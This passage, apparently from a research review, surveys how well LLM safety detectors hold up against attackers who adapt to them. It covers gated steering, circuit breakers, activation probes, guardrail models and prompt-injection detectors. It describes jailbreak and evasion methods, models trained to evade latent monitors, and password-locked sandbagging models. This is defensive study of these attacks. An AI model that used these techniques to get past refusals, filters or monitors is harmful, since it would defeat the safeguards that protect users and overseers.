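Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, compared CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer with always-on steering. For each of four models, they chose 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They then had another model write 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless lookalikes that kept either its structure or its alarming words. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmless lookalikes answered:

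| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Every input | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |

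CAST raises false alarms much more often here than in Lee and colleagues' test, because these harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Its recall also looks low, given that nobody designed the harmful prompts to evade it. If its refusal vector worked as well as the always-on one, the gate fired on only about 58% of the harmful prompts on Gemma and 88% on Llama.

AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both measures on all four models, but it made the kind of mistakes a detector makes. On Llama, it refused most harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful one, but few that shared its alarming words. Its score seems to have depended more on a request's form than on its content.

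The graded methods also lowered scores more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AlphaSteer lowered the models' scores by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points and AdaSteer by 2.5 to 11.9, compared with 0.1 to 3.4 for CAST. This is probably because a switch leaves the activations unchanged when it is not triggered, while a graded method changes them at least slightly on almost every prompt. The null-space constraint limits these changes only on prompts that resemble the harmless sample. MMLU scores can also fail to reflect a gate's mistakes. On Llama, CAST lowered the score by less than 0.1 points but made the model refuse about a quarter of the lookalikes it would otherwise have answered.

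### Attackers with internal access

These comparisons use variants or published attacks that nobody adapted to the gate. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) attacked AdaSteer with white-box access and the ability to edit activations while the model was running. Three automated judges scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 across three models. The paper doesn't give scores for AdaSteer without an attack, so it's unclear how much of the harm the attack caused.

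Someone who can edit a model's activations could also switch AdaSteer off, so the result matters most for open models, which users run on their own computers. It is weak evidence about hosted models, where attackers can only send prompts. A more informative test for those would use an attacker who knows how the gate works but has to evade it through prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test gated steering, but their attack on a probe moved the scores of harmful prompts into the harmless range, which suggests that gates built on similar scores would be vulnerable.

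### When reasoning works against the steering

Steering can also lose some of its effect after the gate has fired. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text influences the answer along with the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal, the opposite of what a safeguard does, and varied what happened to its reasoning:

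| Steering away from refusal | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The model's original reasoning, when left in place, blocked much of the steering's effect. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering reinforced the effect, and preserved about half of it even after Yang and colleagues turned the steering off.

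They tested only one model, and did not test whether reasoning that favours a harmful answer can resist a push towards refusal. Sheng and colleagues say they have not tested AlphaSteer on reasoning models. If the effect does work in both directions, the timing of the gate matters. CAST checks the prompt and steers from the start of the response, so the model would write its reasoning under steering, as in the 94% case. A gate that fires only after the model has reasoned towards a harmful answer would be closer to the 39% case, and might need to discard the reasoning as well as steer the answer.

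## Do circuit breakers work without a detector?

Unlike gated steering, circuit breakers don't compute a score that an attacker could search for prompts to lower. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models so that the activations behind a harmful answer become useless to the rest of the network, and the answer breaks down. They expected this to work whichever attack was used, because they thought the activations that produce a harmful answer don't depend on the attack. If they are right, a developer would only have to cover the kinds of harmful output, not every prompt that might lead to them, and would not need a separate guardrail model.

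### How representation rerouting works

The training method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of examples. The Circuit Breaker Set contains harmful text, and the Retain Set contains text the model should keep handling as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

When a model already refuses harmful requests, a harmful request mostly brings up the activations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that leave out the request and keep the harmful answer. For Llama-3, they also put refusals in the Retain Set so that the training would not damage the model's existing refusals.

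During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being changed. Let h be the original activations at some layer and h′ the new ones. For harmful text, the training tries to reduce this loss:

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so the loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and pushing further earns nothing. For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

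L_keep = ‖h − h′‖

Suppose a harmful answer originally has activations (3, 4). L_harm is 1 if they stay the same and 0 if they change to (4, −3). If a harmless text's activations change from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), L_keep is 0.5.

At step t of T, the total loss is:

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_harm + α(t/2T)·L_keep

The constant α scales both losses. At the start of training, only the loss on harmful text counts, and by the end the two losses have equal weight. On Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only a small set of added weights. The later layers are still tuned to the original directions, so they can extract little from the rerouted activations. The model's score on a test of conversational ability barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

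### Signs of a hidden detector

The finished model has to scramble its activations for harmful text and leave them alone for harmless text, so something in its weights must distinguish the two. There is no separate score to read or threshold to adjust. AlphaSteer's matrix was similar, since it combined a score and a push in one operation.

Circuit breakers also make the mistakes one would expect of a detector. Llama-3 refused 2.2% of harmless WildChat conversations before circuit-breaker training and 6.2% after. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category, but in other categories it depended on how close they were to the training examples. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime alone.

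They also built an explicit detector for comparison. They trained a probe on the same two sets, had it read every word of the answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the probe fired. They set its threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of harmless conversations. On Llama-3, the percentages came out like this:

| Test | Original model | With probe | With circuit breakers |
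|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no attack | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Automated black-box attack | 17.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Automated white-box attack | 44.5 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Attack on input embeddings | 80.4 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Harmless conversations refused | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Every row except the last gives the attack success rate. Circuit breakers did better throughout, but the probe achieved most of the same reduction. On Mistral-7B the two were closer, averaging 14.3% for the probe and 11.2% for circuit breakers, and the probe did slightly better against two of the attacks. The comparison favors the probe, though, because the attackers didn't know about it and so didn't try to fool it.

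*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from an attack that beat circuit breakers. Bailey and colleagues used white-box access to search for a single addition to the input that would make the circuit-breaker model answer harmful requests in general. The addition they found worked on 95% of test requests. They then trained several monitors on the same model's activations. The attack wasn't designed to fool these monitors, but many of them scored harmful requests with the addition as harmless, and some caught none. When Bailey and colleagues attacked the ordinary Llama-3 in the same way, similar monitors usually still caught the attack.

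Their explanation is that circuit breakers contain an "implicit harmfulness detector". To stop the scrambling, the attack had to make the activations look harmless, and activations that get past one detector often get past others. If this is right, the formula for attack success applies here too, with the recall r being the share of attempts in which the scrambling starts, even though no separate component reports this.

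Some of the monitors fit this account less well. One that was trained only on ordinary inputs, to flag unusual ones, caught the attack better on the circuit-breaker model than on the original. Probes that read the answer also kept catching the attack, although the scores they gave it moved much closer to those of harmless text. Circuit breakers also act on the answer's activations, so an attack that fools them might have been expected to fool these probes too. The hidden detector probably overlaps with the external ones but isn't identical to any of them.

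### How the protection held up

Zou and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. The average covers plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. All the tests were single-turn, meaning the attacker sent one message and got one answer.

In those tests, the attack that worked best on Llama-3 manipulated the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each word or piece of a word before its first layer. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% of the time on Mistral, where two other attacks did better. Someone running the model on their own computer can feed in any numbers, including ones that no text would produce, while someone typing into a chat window can only use the lists that belong to real text.

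A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both success rates to 100%. Small changes to the original attack raised the rates to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. The rest of the increase came from collecting 20 answers per request as the attack progressed and counting a success if any of them was harmful. The same attack succeeded 100% of the time against three ordinary models, so circuit breakers added no protection against it but weren't unusually weak either.

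Schwinn and Geisler themselves call access to input embeddings unrealistically strong for proprietary models, and consider it relevant mostly to open ones. Editing a model's activations, or using its weights to work out a prompt, also requires access that users of a closed model don't have, although a prompt worked out on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. In 2024, however, some closed models, including Claude, let users write the first words of the model's answer. Circuit breakers worked well against this attack, which succeeded 84.9% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 3.3% of the time against the circuit-breaker version.

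Ordinary conversation was a more practical problem. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) had another AI model talk to Zou and colleagues' Llama-3 with circuit breakers for up to ten turns, gradually approaching a harmful goal. The attacking model saw only the replies. They ran 20 conversations for each of ten goals, and an automated judge scored 54.2% as successful, only slightly fewer than without circuit breakers. The judge's scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own, so the exact figure is uncertain.

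To find out why, they carried out five successful conversations by hand and examined the activations of the final, harmful answer. They trained a probe on the circuit breakers' own two data sets, and it classified 99.9% of words correctly on new single-turn examples. But when the probe was given the whole conversation, it classified most of the words in the harmful answer as harmless. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request and kept the same answer, the answer's activations moved back towards those of the harmful examples. In the formula, r was high for blunt requests and low for conversations, and the training examples were single exchanges.

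The probe's results were nearly identical when Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted all the earlier turns into one long prompt, so the conversation format made almost no difference. Training circuit breakers on multi-turn examples would therefore mean teaching them to judge an answer in its context, which is harder than recognising the format.

A model's activations may contain enough information to detect multi-turn attacks. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three kinds of these attacks on three open models without circuit breakers. They measured activations at the end of the attacker's messages, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them in the model's answer. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially in the middle and later layers. The direction in the activations that best separated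 them came from conversations rather than single prompts. It also differed between kinds of attack, and a direction fitted to one worked only moderately well on the others. A detector trained on conversations should therefore catch more attacks than one trained on single requests, but it might still miss a new kind.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had also used. Their attacker was an AI model that learned from feedback on its earlier prompts. It wrote ordinary text, so it needed no control over the embeddings. It had a large computing budget and could make repeated attempts, though a company might prevent those by banning accounts. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that circuit breakers would work regardless of the attack.

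### Where circuit breakers are hard to undo

Most of these attacks keep the scrambling from starting. Repairing an answer once the scrambling has started seems to be much harder. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) came across this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, while studying models that hide what they can do. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the correct answers without the password.

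Their main tool is a fixed edit to the activations:

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v + t·v

The vector v, scaled to length 1, is the direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour. The edit replaces the component of the activations h along v with t, its typical value when the password is present. With v = (1, 0) and t = 5, the activations (−2, 3) become (5, 3). On eleven models with a plain password lock, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy lost to the lock. Fine-tuning, which retrains the weights, recovered 90% to 103%.

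Le and colleagues then added circuit breakers that scrambled the activations whenever the password was missing. The same edit now made the answers slightly worse, with a recovery of −11%, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. A more flexible edit reproduced the unlocked activations almost exactly along the direction that mattered, but still recovered nothing. Le and colleagues attribute this to the retrained weights, which scramble the activations again in the layers after the edit. The model still had the knowledge, since accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of its previous level and removing the added weights restored the plain lock.

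Le and colleagues tested the edit on another circuit-broken model, released with an earlier benchmark. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they looked only at which option the model favoured. But much of the text the edited model wrote was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

These results count against the simplest version of the hidden-detector argument. Setting one direction to its harmless value would keep a gate like CAST's from triggering if the gate relied on that direction, but it didn't disable circuit breakers. Whatever separates harmful cases from harmless ones must be spread over several layers or directions. However, Le and colleagues applied the same edit to every question, and they note that attacks fitted to individual inputs do break circuit breakers. Their experiments also required access to activations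 or weights. An attacker who can only send prompts would probably do better to avoid triggering the scrambling.

### Does ordinary refusal training contain a detector too?

Developers usually train models to refuse by showing them examples of good and bad responses, without adding a classifier. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (*Targeting Alignment*, 2025) argue that this training builds a safety classifier into the model anyway. They attached a small classifier to the first layers of a model and trained it to predict whether the full model would refuse. Across five models, the best of these classifiers reached an F1 score above 80% using as little as a fifth of the model.

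That alone proves little, because any model that refuses some requests and answers others is sorting them somehow, and the early layers might only contain clues that correlate with the outcome. In a more convincing test, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used white-box access to attack a classifier built from half of Llama 2, then tried the resulting prompts on the full model. These prompts succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% for direct attacks on the full model. The extracted part must therefore have captured much of what the refusals depended on.

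Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the fixed text that follows every request, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so harmful requests that it would answer were grouped with harmless ones.

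Zhao and colleagues tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal by steering models' activations. They gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, while a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly produces words typical of refusals and may not represent the idea of declining. The objection weakens their reading of the refusal direction more than it weakens their evidence that the harmfulness direction is different.

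If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, a jailbreak can succeed even when the model has recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal can therefore catch attacks that get past the refusal. Their detector correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guardrail model.

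Some jailbreaks weaken the signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Asking the model to play a character weakened only the refusal signal, rewording the request weakened only the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in computer code weakened both. While the model was writing its harmful answer, the harmfulness signal came back strongly for the first two attacks and moderately for the one using code. By then the model had begun to comply, and it usually continued.

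Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the parts that connect the two steps. In an earlier study, he had found that probes could identify politically sensitive questions in four models with 94% to 99% accuracy. Detection evidently didn't determine how the models responded, since one mostly wrote propaganda and another mostly gave accurate answers. He then traced, in three models, a small component in the middle layers that helps start a refusal and several later ones that strengthen it. Disabling the earlier component in Qwen3-8B weakened five of the six later ones he tested.

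When Frank disabled that component in Phi-4-mini, however, the model still refused all 30 test requests. Refusals fell to 18 only when he intervened in 26 components across many layers. The path from detection to refusal seems redundant enough that no single component determines whether the model refuses.

An ordinary model can fail to refuse because it misses the harm or because detection is only weakly connected to refusal. Strengthening the connection through training should help only with the second problem. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful text, in both the prompt and the answer. Average attack success fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its previous level on both models, without more refusals of harmless requests. They tested standard black-box jailbreaks. An attacker who designed prompts against the new training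 would try to keep the harmfulness signal low throughout the answer.

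## How do detectors fare against attackers who adapt to them?

Researchers in image recognition faced this problem years before chatbots were widely used. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network mislabels it. Attempts to make networks label such images correctly kept failing, so researchers started building detectors to reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and got past all of them.

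The detectors faced three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector and tried only to fool the image classifier. The second had full access to the internals of both the classifier and the detector. The third knew how the developers had trained the detector but had no access to the detector itself, so it trained a copy on other data and attacked the copy.

Against the first attacker, two of the detectors caught 98% and 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits. The second attacker evaded both every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than it would have with no detector. The third succeeded 98% of the time without access to the detector's weights, so hiding them gave almost no protection.

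Detectors had done better in earlier tests partly because those tests used weak attacks. One detector, which read the network's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that still wasn't designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%.

Another detector relied on the fact that attacks on handwritten digits happened to change the images' blank border. This difference disappeared on colour photographs, and even on digits an attacker could leave the border alone.

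The detector that held up best ran the network on each image many times with random parts switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied. It looked fairly robust against Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, still catching 60% of the images. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time, though it had to alter colour images about five times as much as an attack with no detector to evade.

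### Probes

Bailey and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in December 2024. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B with plainly harmful and harmless text, set the false positive rate at 1%, and tried them on published types of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. Two kinds of probe caught more than 90% of attempts for the median type of jailbreak: logistic regression probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, and MLP probes, which are small neural networks.

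Bailey and colleagues attacked the probes by searching for additions to the prompt that would produce a harmful answer and also lower the probe's score. With white-box access and control over the input embeddings, they could often cut recall from 100% to zero while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time.

As in the circuit-breaker tests, an attack that fooled one detector often fooled others. For instance, attacks on logistic regression probes also fooled MLP probes. Attacks on an anomaly detector trained only on ordinary activations also fooled probes applied to the prompt. This is probably because activations that pass as ordinary also pass as harmless. An attacker might therefore not need to know which detector a developer uses.

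Retraining a probe on past attacks didn't stop new ones from working. In each round, Bailey and colleagues trained the probe on all the attacks so far and then attacked it again. After more than 70 rounds, the probe recognised every earlier attack, but the researchers could still find a new one that it missed. They don't rule out that an attacker would eventually run out of new attacks, but they saw no clear sign of it. They ran this experiment only on probes that read the prompt.

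The attacks were much weaker when the attacker had to use real text. They produced harmful answers less often and only partly fooled probes that read the model's answer, which were also harder to fool in the other experiments. The attacker saw the model's output probabilities and the probe's exact score, which is more than most users of a hosted model see, but Bailey and colleagues still had to search for a separate attack for each of 20 requests. They looked for a single piece of text that would work on many requests and didn't find one.

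Evasion also made the model worse at a harder task. Bailey and colleagues trained probes to detect when Gemma-2-2B, a small model, was writing SQL database queries. Under attack, the model still wrote SQL without setting off the probes, but more of its queries were wrong, and accuracy fell further as the attack had to fool probes at more layers. Nikolić and colleagues saw a similar loss with jailbreaks, but the SQL result covers only one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence that evading a probe would spoil the answers to dangerous requests.

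### What later work on probes adds

Bailey and colleagues didn't test attackers who can see only whether the probe fired. Blandfort and Graham (2025) came closer in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. Their probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, flags high-stakes conversations. Given a high-stakes conversation and an ordinary one, it scored the high-stakes one higher about 91% of the time. They asked GPT-5 to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss. After each round, they told GPT-5 which ones had worked and briefly why.

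In the first round, 8% of GPT-5's attempts to make the probe miss cases worked, compared with 63.6% in the second half of the rounds. When the task was to cause false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%. GPT-5 found, for example, that the probe missed serious hospital matters described in a bland, procedural tone. A weaker attacking model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed at about 4% on missed cases, so the result depends a lot on which model is attacking.

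GPT-5's task was easier than jailbreaking because it could invent any conversation, while a real attacker has to disguise a particular request and get a useful answer to it. Another version of GPT-5 decided which conversations were really high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels. The study is better evidence that feedback helps attackers than of how often a jailbreak would get past a probe.

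Other researchers have trained the monitored model itself to evade probes. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), models that received only a reward for evasion learned to fool some kinds of probe but not others. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B to hide harmless topics, such as Finnish or HTML, from probes when the prompt contained a certain cue. The cue also sharply reduced the recall of safety probes not used in the training.

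*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) gave models a probe's verdicts on earlier responses. Ordinary models didn't evade the probe, but they shifted their activations along the direction it measured, and multiplying that shift by eight let them evade it. After fine-tuning, models evaded probes that weren't used in the training, with little loss of ability. These results matter mainly for open models and for the possibility that a model might one day evade monitoring without anyone asking it to.

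Defenders have tried to stop attackers from practising on a copy of the detector, as Carlini and Wagner's third attacker did. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. An attacker who knows the method can build a copy with a different key, but prompts that fool the copy should be much less likely to fool the real monitor. The paper considers only attackers who can't query the real monitor, but users of a public chatbot often effectively can.

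### Guardrail models

Most guardrail models are fairly small language models fine-tuned for the job. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 of them, plus a general-purpose Mistral model with two sets of instructions, for 15 in all. They used 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

Some of their changes to the prompts took no technical skill, such as misspelling keywords or hinting at the request. Others used jailbreak templates from the internet. The most demanding used white-box access to the guardrail to find a few extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that made it classify the prompt as safe. These are the shares of harmful prompts that three of the guardrails missed:

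| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 28% |
| Misspelled keywords, best of five variants | 20% | 2% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords, best of six variants | 32% | 2% | 64% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | 7% | 49% |
| Public jailbreak templates, average | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Public jailbreak templates, best of 84 | 100% | 2% | 100% |
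| One added token | 54% | 32% | 61% |
| Four added tokens | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Adding a single token worked 44.5% of the time on average across all 15 models, and adding four worked at least 81% of the time on every model. When Bassani and Sanchez counted in February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The two template rows show that an average can greatly understate how vulnerable a detector is. A typical template got past Llama Guard 10% of the time, but for each of the 100 harmful prompts, at least one of the 84 templates worked.

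Granite Guardian looks much stronger, but partly because it flags anything unusual. It flagged 1% of harmless prompts in their original form, 7% to 27% when they contained misspellings, and 92% when their keywords were disguised in one particular way. The misspelling figures are more relevant to ordinary use, since many people make typos but few disguise keywords in harmless questions.

The percentages in the table correspond to 1 − r, not to attack success, because the main model may still refuse. Bassani and Sanchez tested only English prompts and mostly models of up to about 10 billion parameters. They did not test commercial moderation services.

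### Prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences in their October 2025 study, including four detectors that screen the material an agent reads. Three are small classifiers trained on known attacks and ordinary text, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. They measured the whole system, so an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the injected instruction.

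For each defence in the study, they chose whichever attacks seemed most promising from four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort. Against the detectors they used search and people. In the search, an AI model proposed an injection, received the agent's response along with the detector's score and verdict, and revised its proposal, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, which also supplies a fixed injection that developers often use for testing. The first four columns of numbers give attack success, and the last gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

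| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini, the adaptive attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The Protect AI figures leave out a few scenarios that couldn't work with that detector, which may be why the attack succeeded more often on GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI than with no detector.

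PIGuard noticeably reduced successful attacks on both models, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard hardly affected either attacks or ordinary tasks. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. For example, GPT-5 Mini with Model Armor did better than Gemini with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once.

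### The case against fixed test sets

The GPT-5 Mini results most clearly show why fixed test sets mislead. The standard injection never worked on that model, even without a detector. A developer who added PromptGuard and ran the standard test would have measured 0% attack success and might have credited the detector. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with or without PromptGuard.

A detector may also have seen the test, or something close to it, during training. Bassani and Sanchez found that one published jailbreak almost never got past the four Granite Guardian models, so they reworded it while keeping its logic. The miss rate then rose from 0% to 98% on one model and to between 29% and 52% on the other three. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The best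 was right 85.3% of the time overall, but all ten did substantially worse on new attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks.

Nasr and colleagues argue that security differs from most of machine learning because attackers will look for cases unlike those a defence was trained on. In most other applications, a system that has partly memorised its training examples can still be useful, because future cases will mostly resemble past ones. The researchers report that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

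Fixed tests are still worth running, because they take little effort and a detector that fails on known attacks is clearly weak. Carlini and Wagner also accepted simple attacks as a first step. They asked developers to show that an attacker who knows about the detector fails to evade it, and to report recall at a 1% false positive rate, because a detector with high accuracy can still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

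### Why detectors miss

Detectors fail partly because they learn features that usually accompany harm, and an attacker can change those features while keeping the harm. The blank borders in the digit images were an early example. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for the same weakness. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used for training, but did much worse on other collections of harmful prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 29% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 42% in another, and one on the 70-billion-parameter version caught less than 1%.

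To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts, but 17% or less when GPT-4o also rephrased them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

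Better training data probably fixes some of this. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one of ordinary requests, so the probe could tell the two apart by phrasing alone. Bailey and colleagues included harmless questions that sound dangerous, and their probes worked well on kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. But those probes still failed when someone attacked them directly, so better data doesn't seem to be enough against an adaptive attacker.

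The other cause is that the detector and the main model can read the same text differently. Bassani and Sanchez put their prompts into three simple codes that many general-purpose models can read. For 12 of the 15 guardrails, every harmful prompt got through in at least one of the codes. When a guardrail flagged coded requests, it usually flagged harmless ones in the same code too, which suggests it was reacting to the code and couldn't read the content. A small guardrail in front of a much more capable model is especially vulnerable, since the main model will understand more kinds of disguise.

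A detector may also have less context than the main model. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues looked like routine office instructions. A request to delete a file can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another, so a detector that receives only the text of the request can't flag the attacks without also flagging many legitimate requests. Probes have an advantage because they use the main model's internal representation of the whole prompt. But Bailey and colleagues' results show that probes can still be unreliable, since the model can represent a request well enough to answer it while the probe scores it as harmless.

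### Worst case or realistic cost?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from a successful adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. This is the usual approach in computer security, where defenders assume that the attacker knows how the system works. On this view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented chips isn't secure, and a failed attack never proves that a defence is robust.

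For a company running a chatbot, the more practical question is how many people will get past its detectors and how much effort it will take them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some value here, since they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

A defence can fail one of the two standards and meet the other. Bailey and colleagues tried retraining the model, while keeping the probe fixed, so that the probe would still recognise harmful activations under attack. Before retraining, a white-box attack took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, cut recall to zero and got harmful answers 95% of the time. After retraining, the attack still cut recall to zero, but it took about 10 hours and got harmful answers 35% of the time. The defence failed the worst-case standard but met the other, because it made the attack about 60 times slower and much less reliable.

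Contestants also got past MELON, a detector in Nasr and colleagues' study, 69 times, but on each of the six models in that challenge, at most 2.4% of their submissions worked. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those must then have come from the material it read. It relies on attackers not knowing about the second run, but this secrecy helped only a little. On Llama-3.3-70B, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

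Whether the effort needed to defeat a detector protects anyone depends partly on how often attackers must repeat it. If one piece of text defeats the detector on many requests, the first person to find it can post it online for others to use. If each request needs its own search, every attacker has to do the work. It therefore matters that Bailey and colleagues found no universal text attack on their probes, although later attackers may find one.

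The argument that detectors make attacks take much more effort is weak for prompt-injection detectors. When the search succeeded on Gemini, it took a median of 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector, compared with 13 with no detector. Those are small numbers, although few real attackers would see the detector's score as this one did. The argument is stronger for probes, at least on hosted models, because the most damaging attacks on probes needed access that ordinary users don't have. But the probe studies leave out the attacker a hosted service is most likely to face, who has a specific harmful request, can send only text, and learns only whether the system blocked it.

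## How much protection do production classifiers give?

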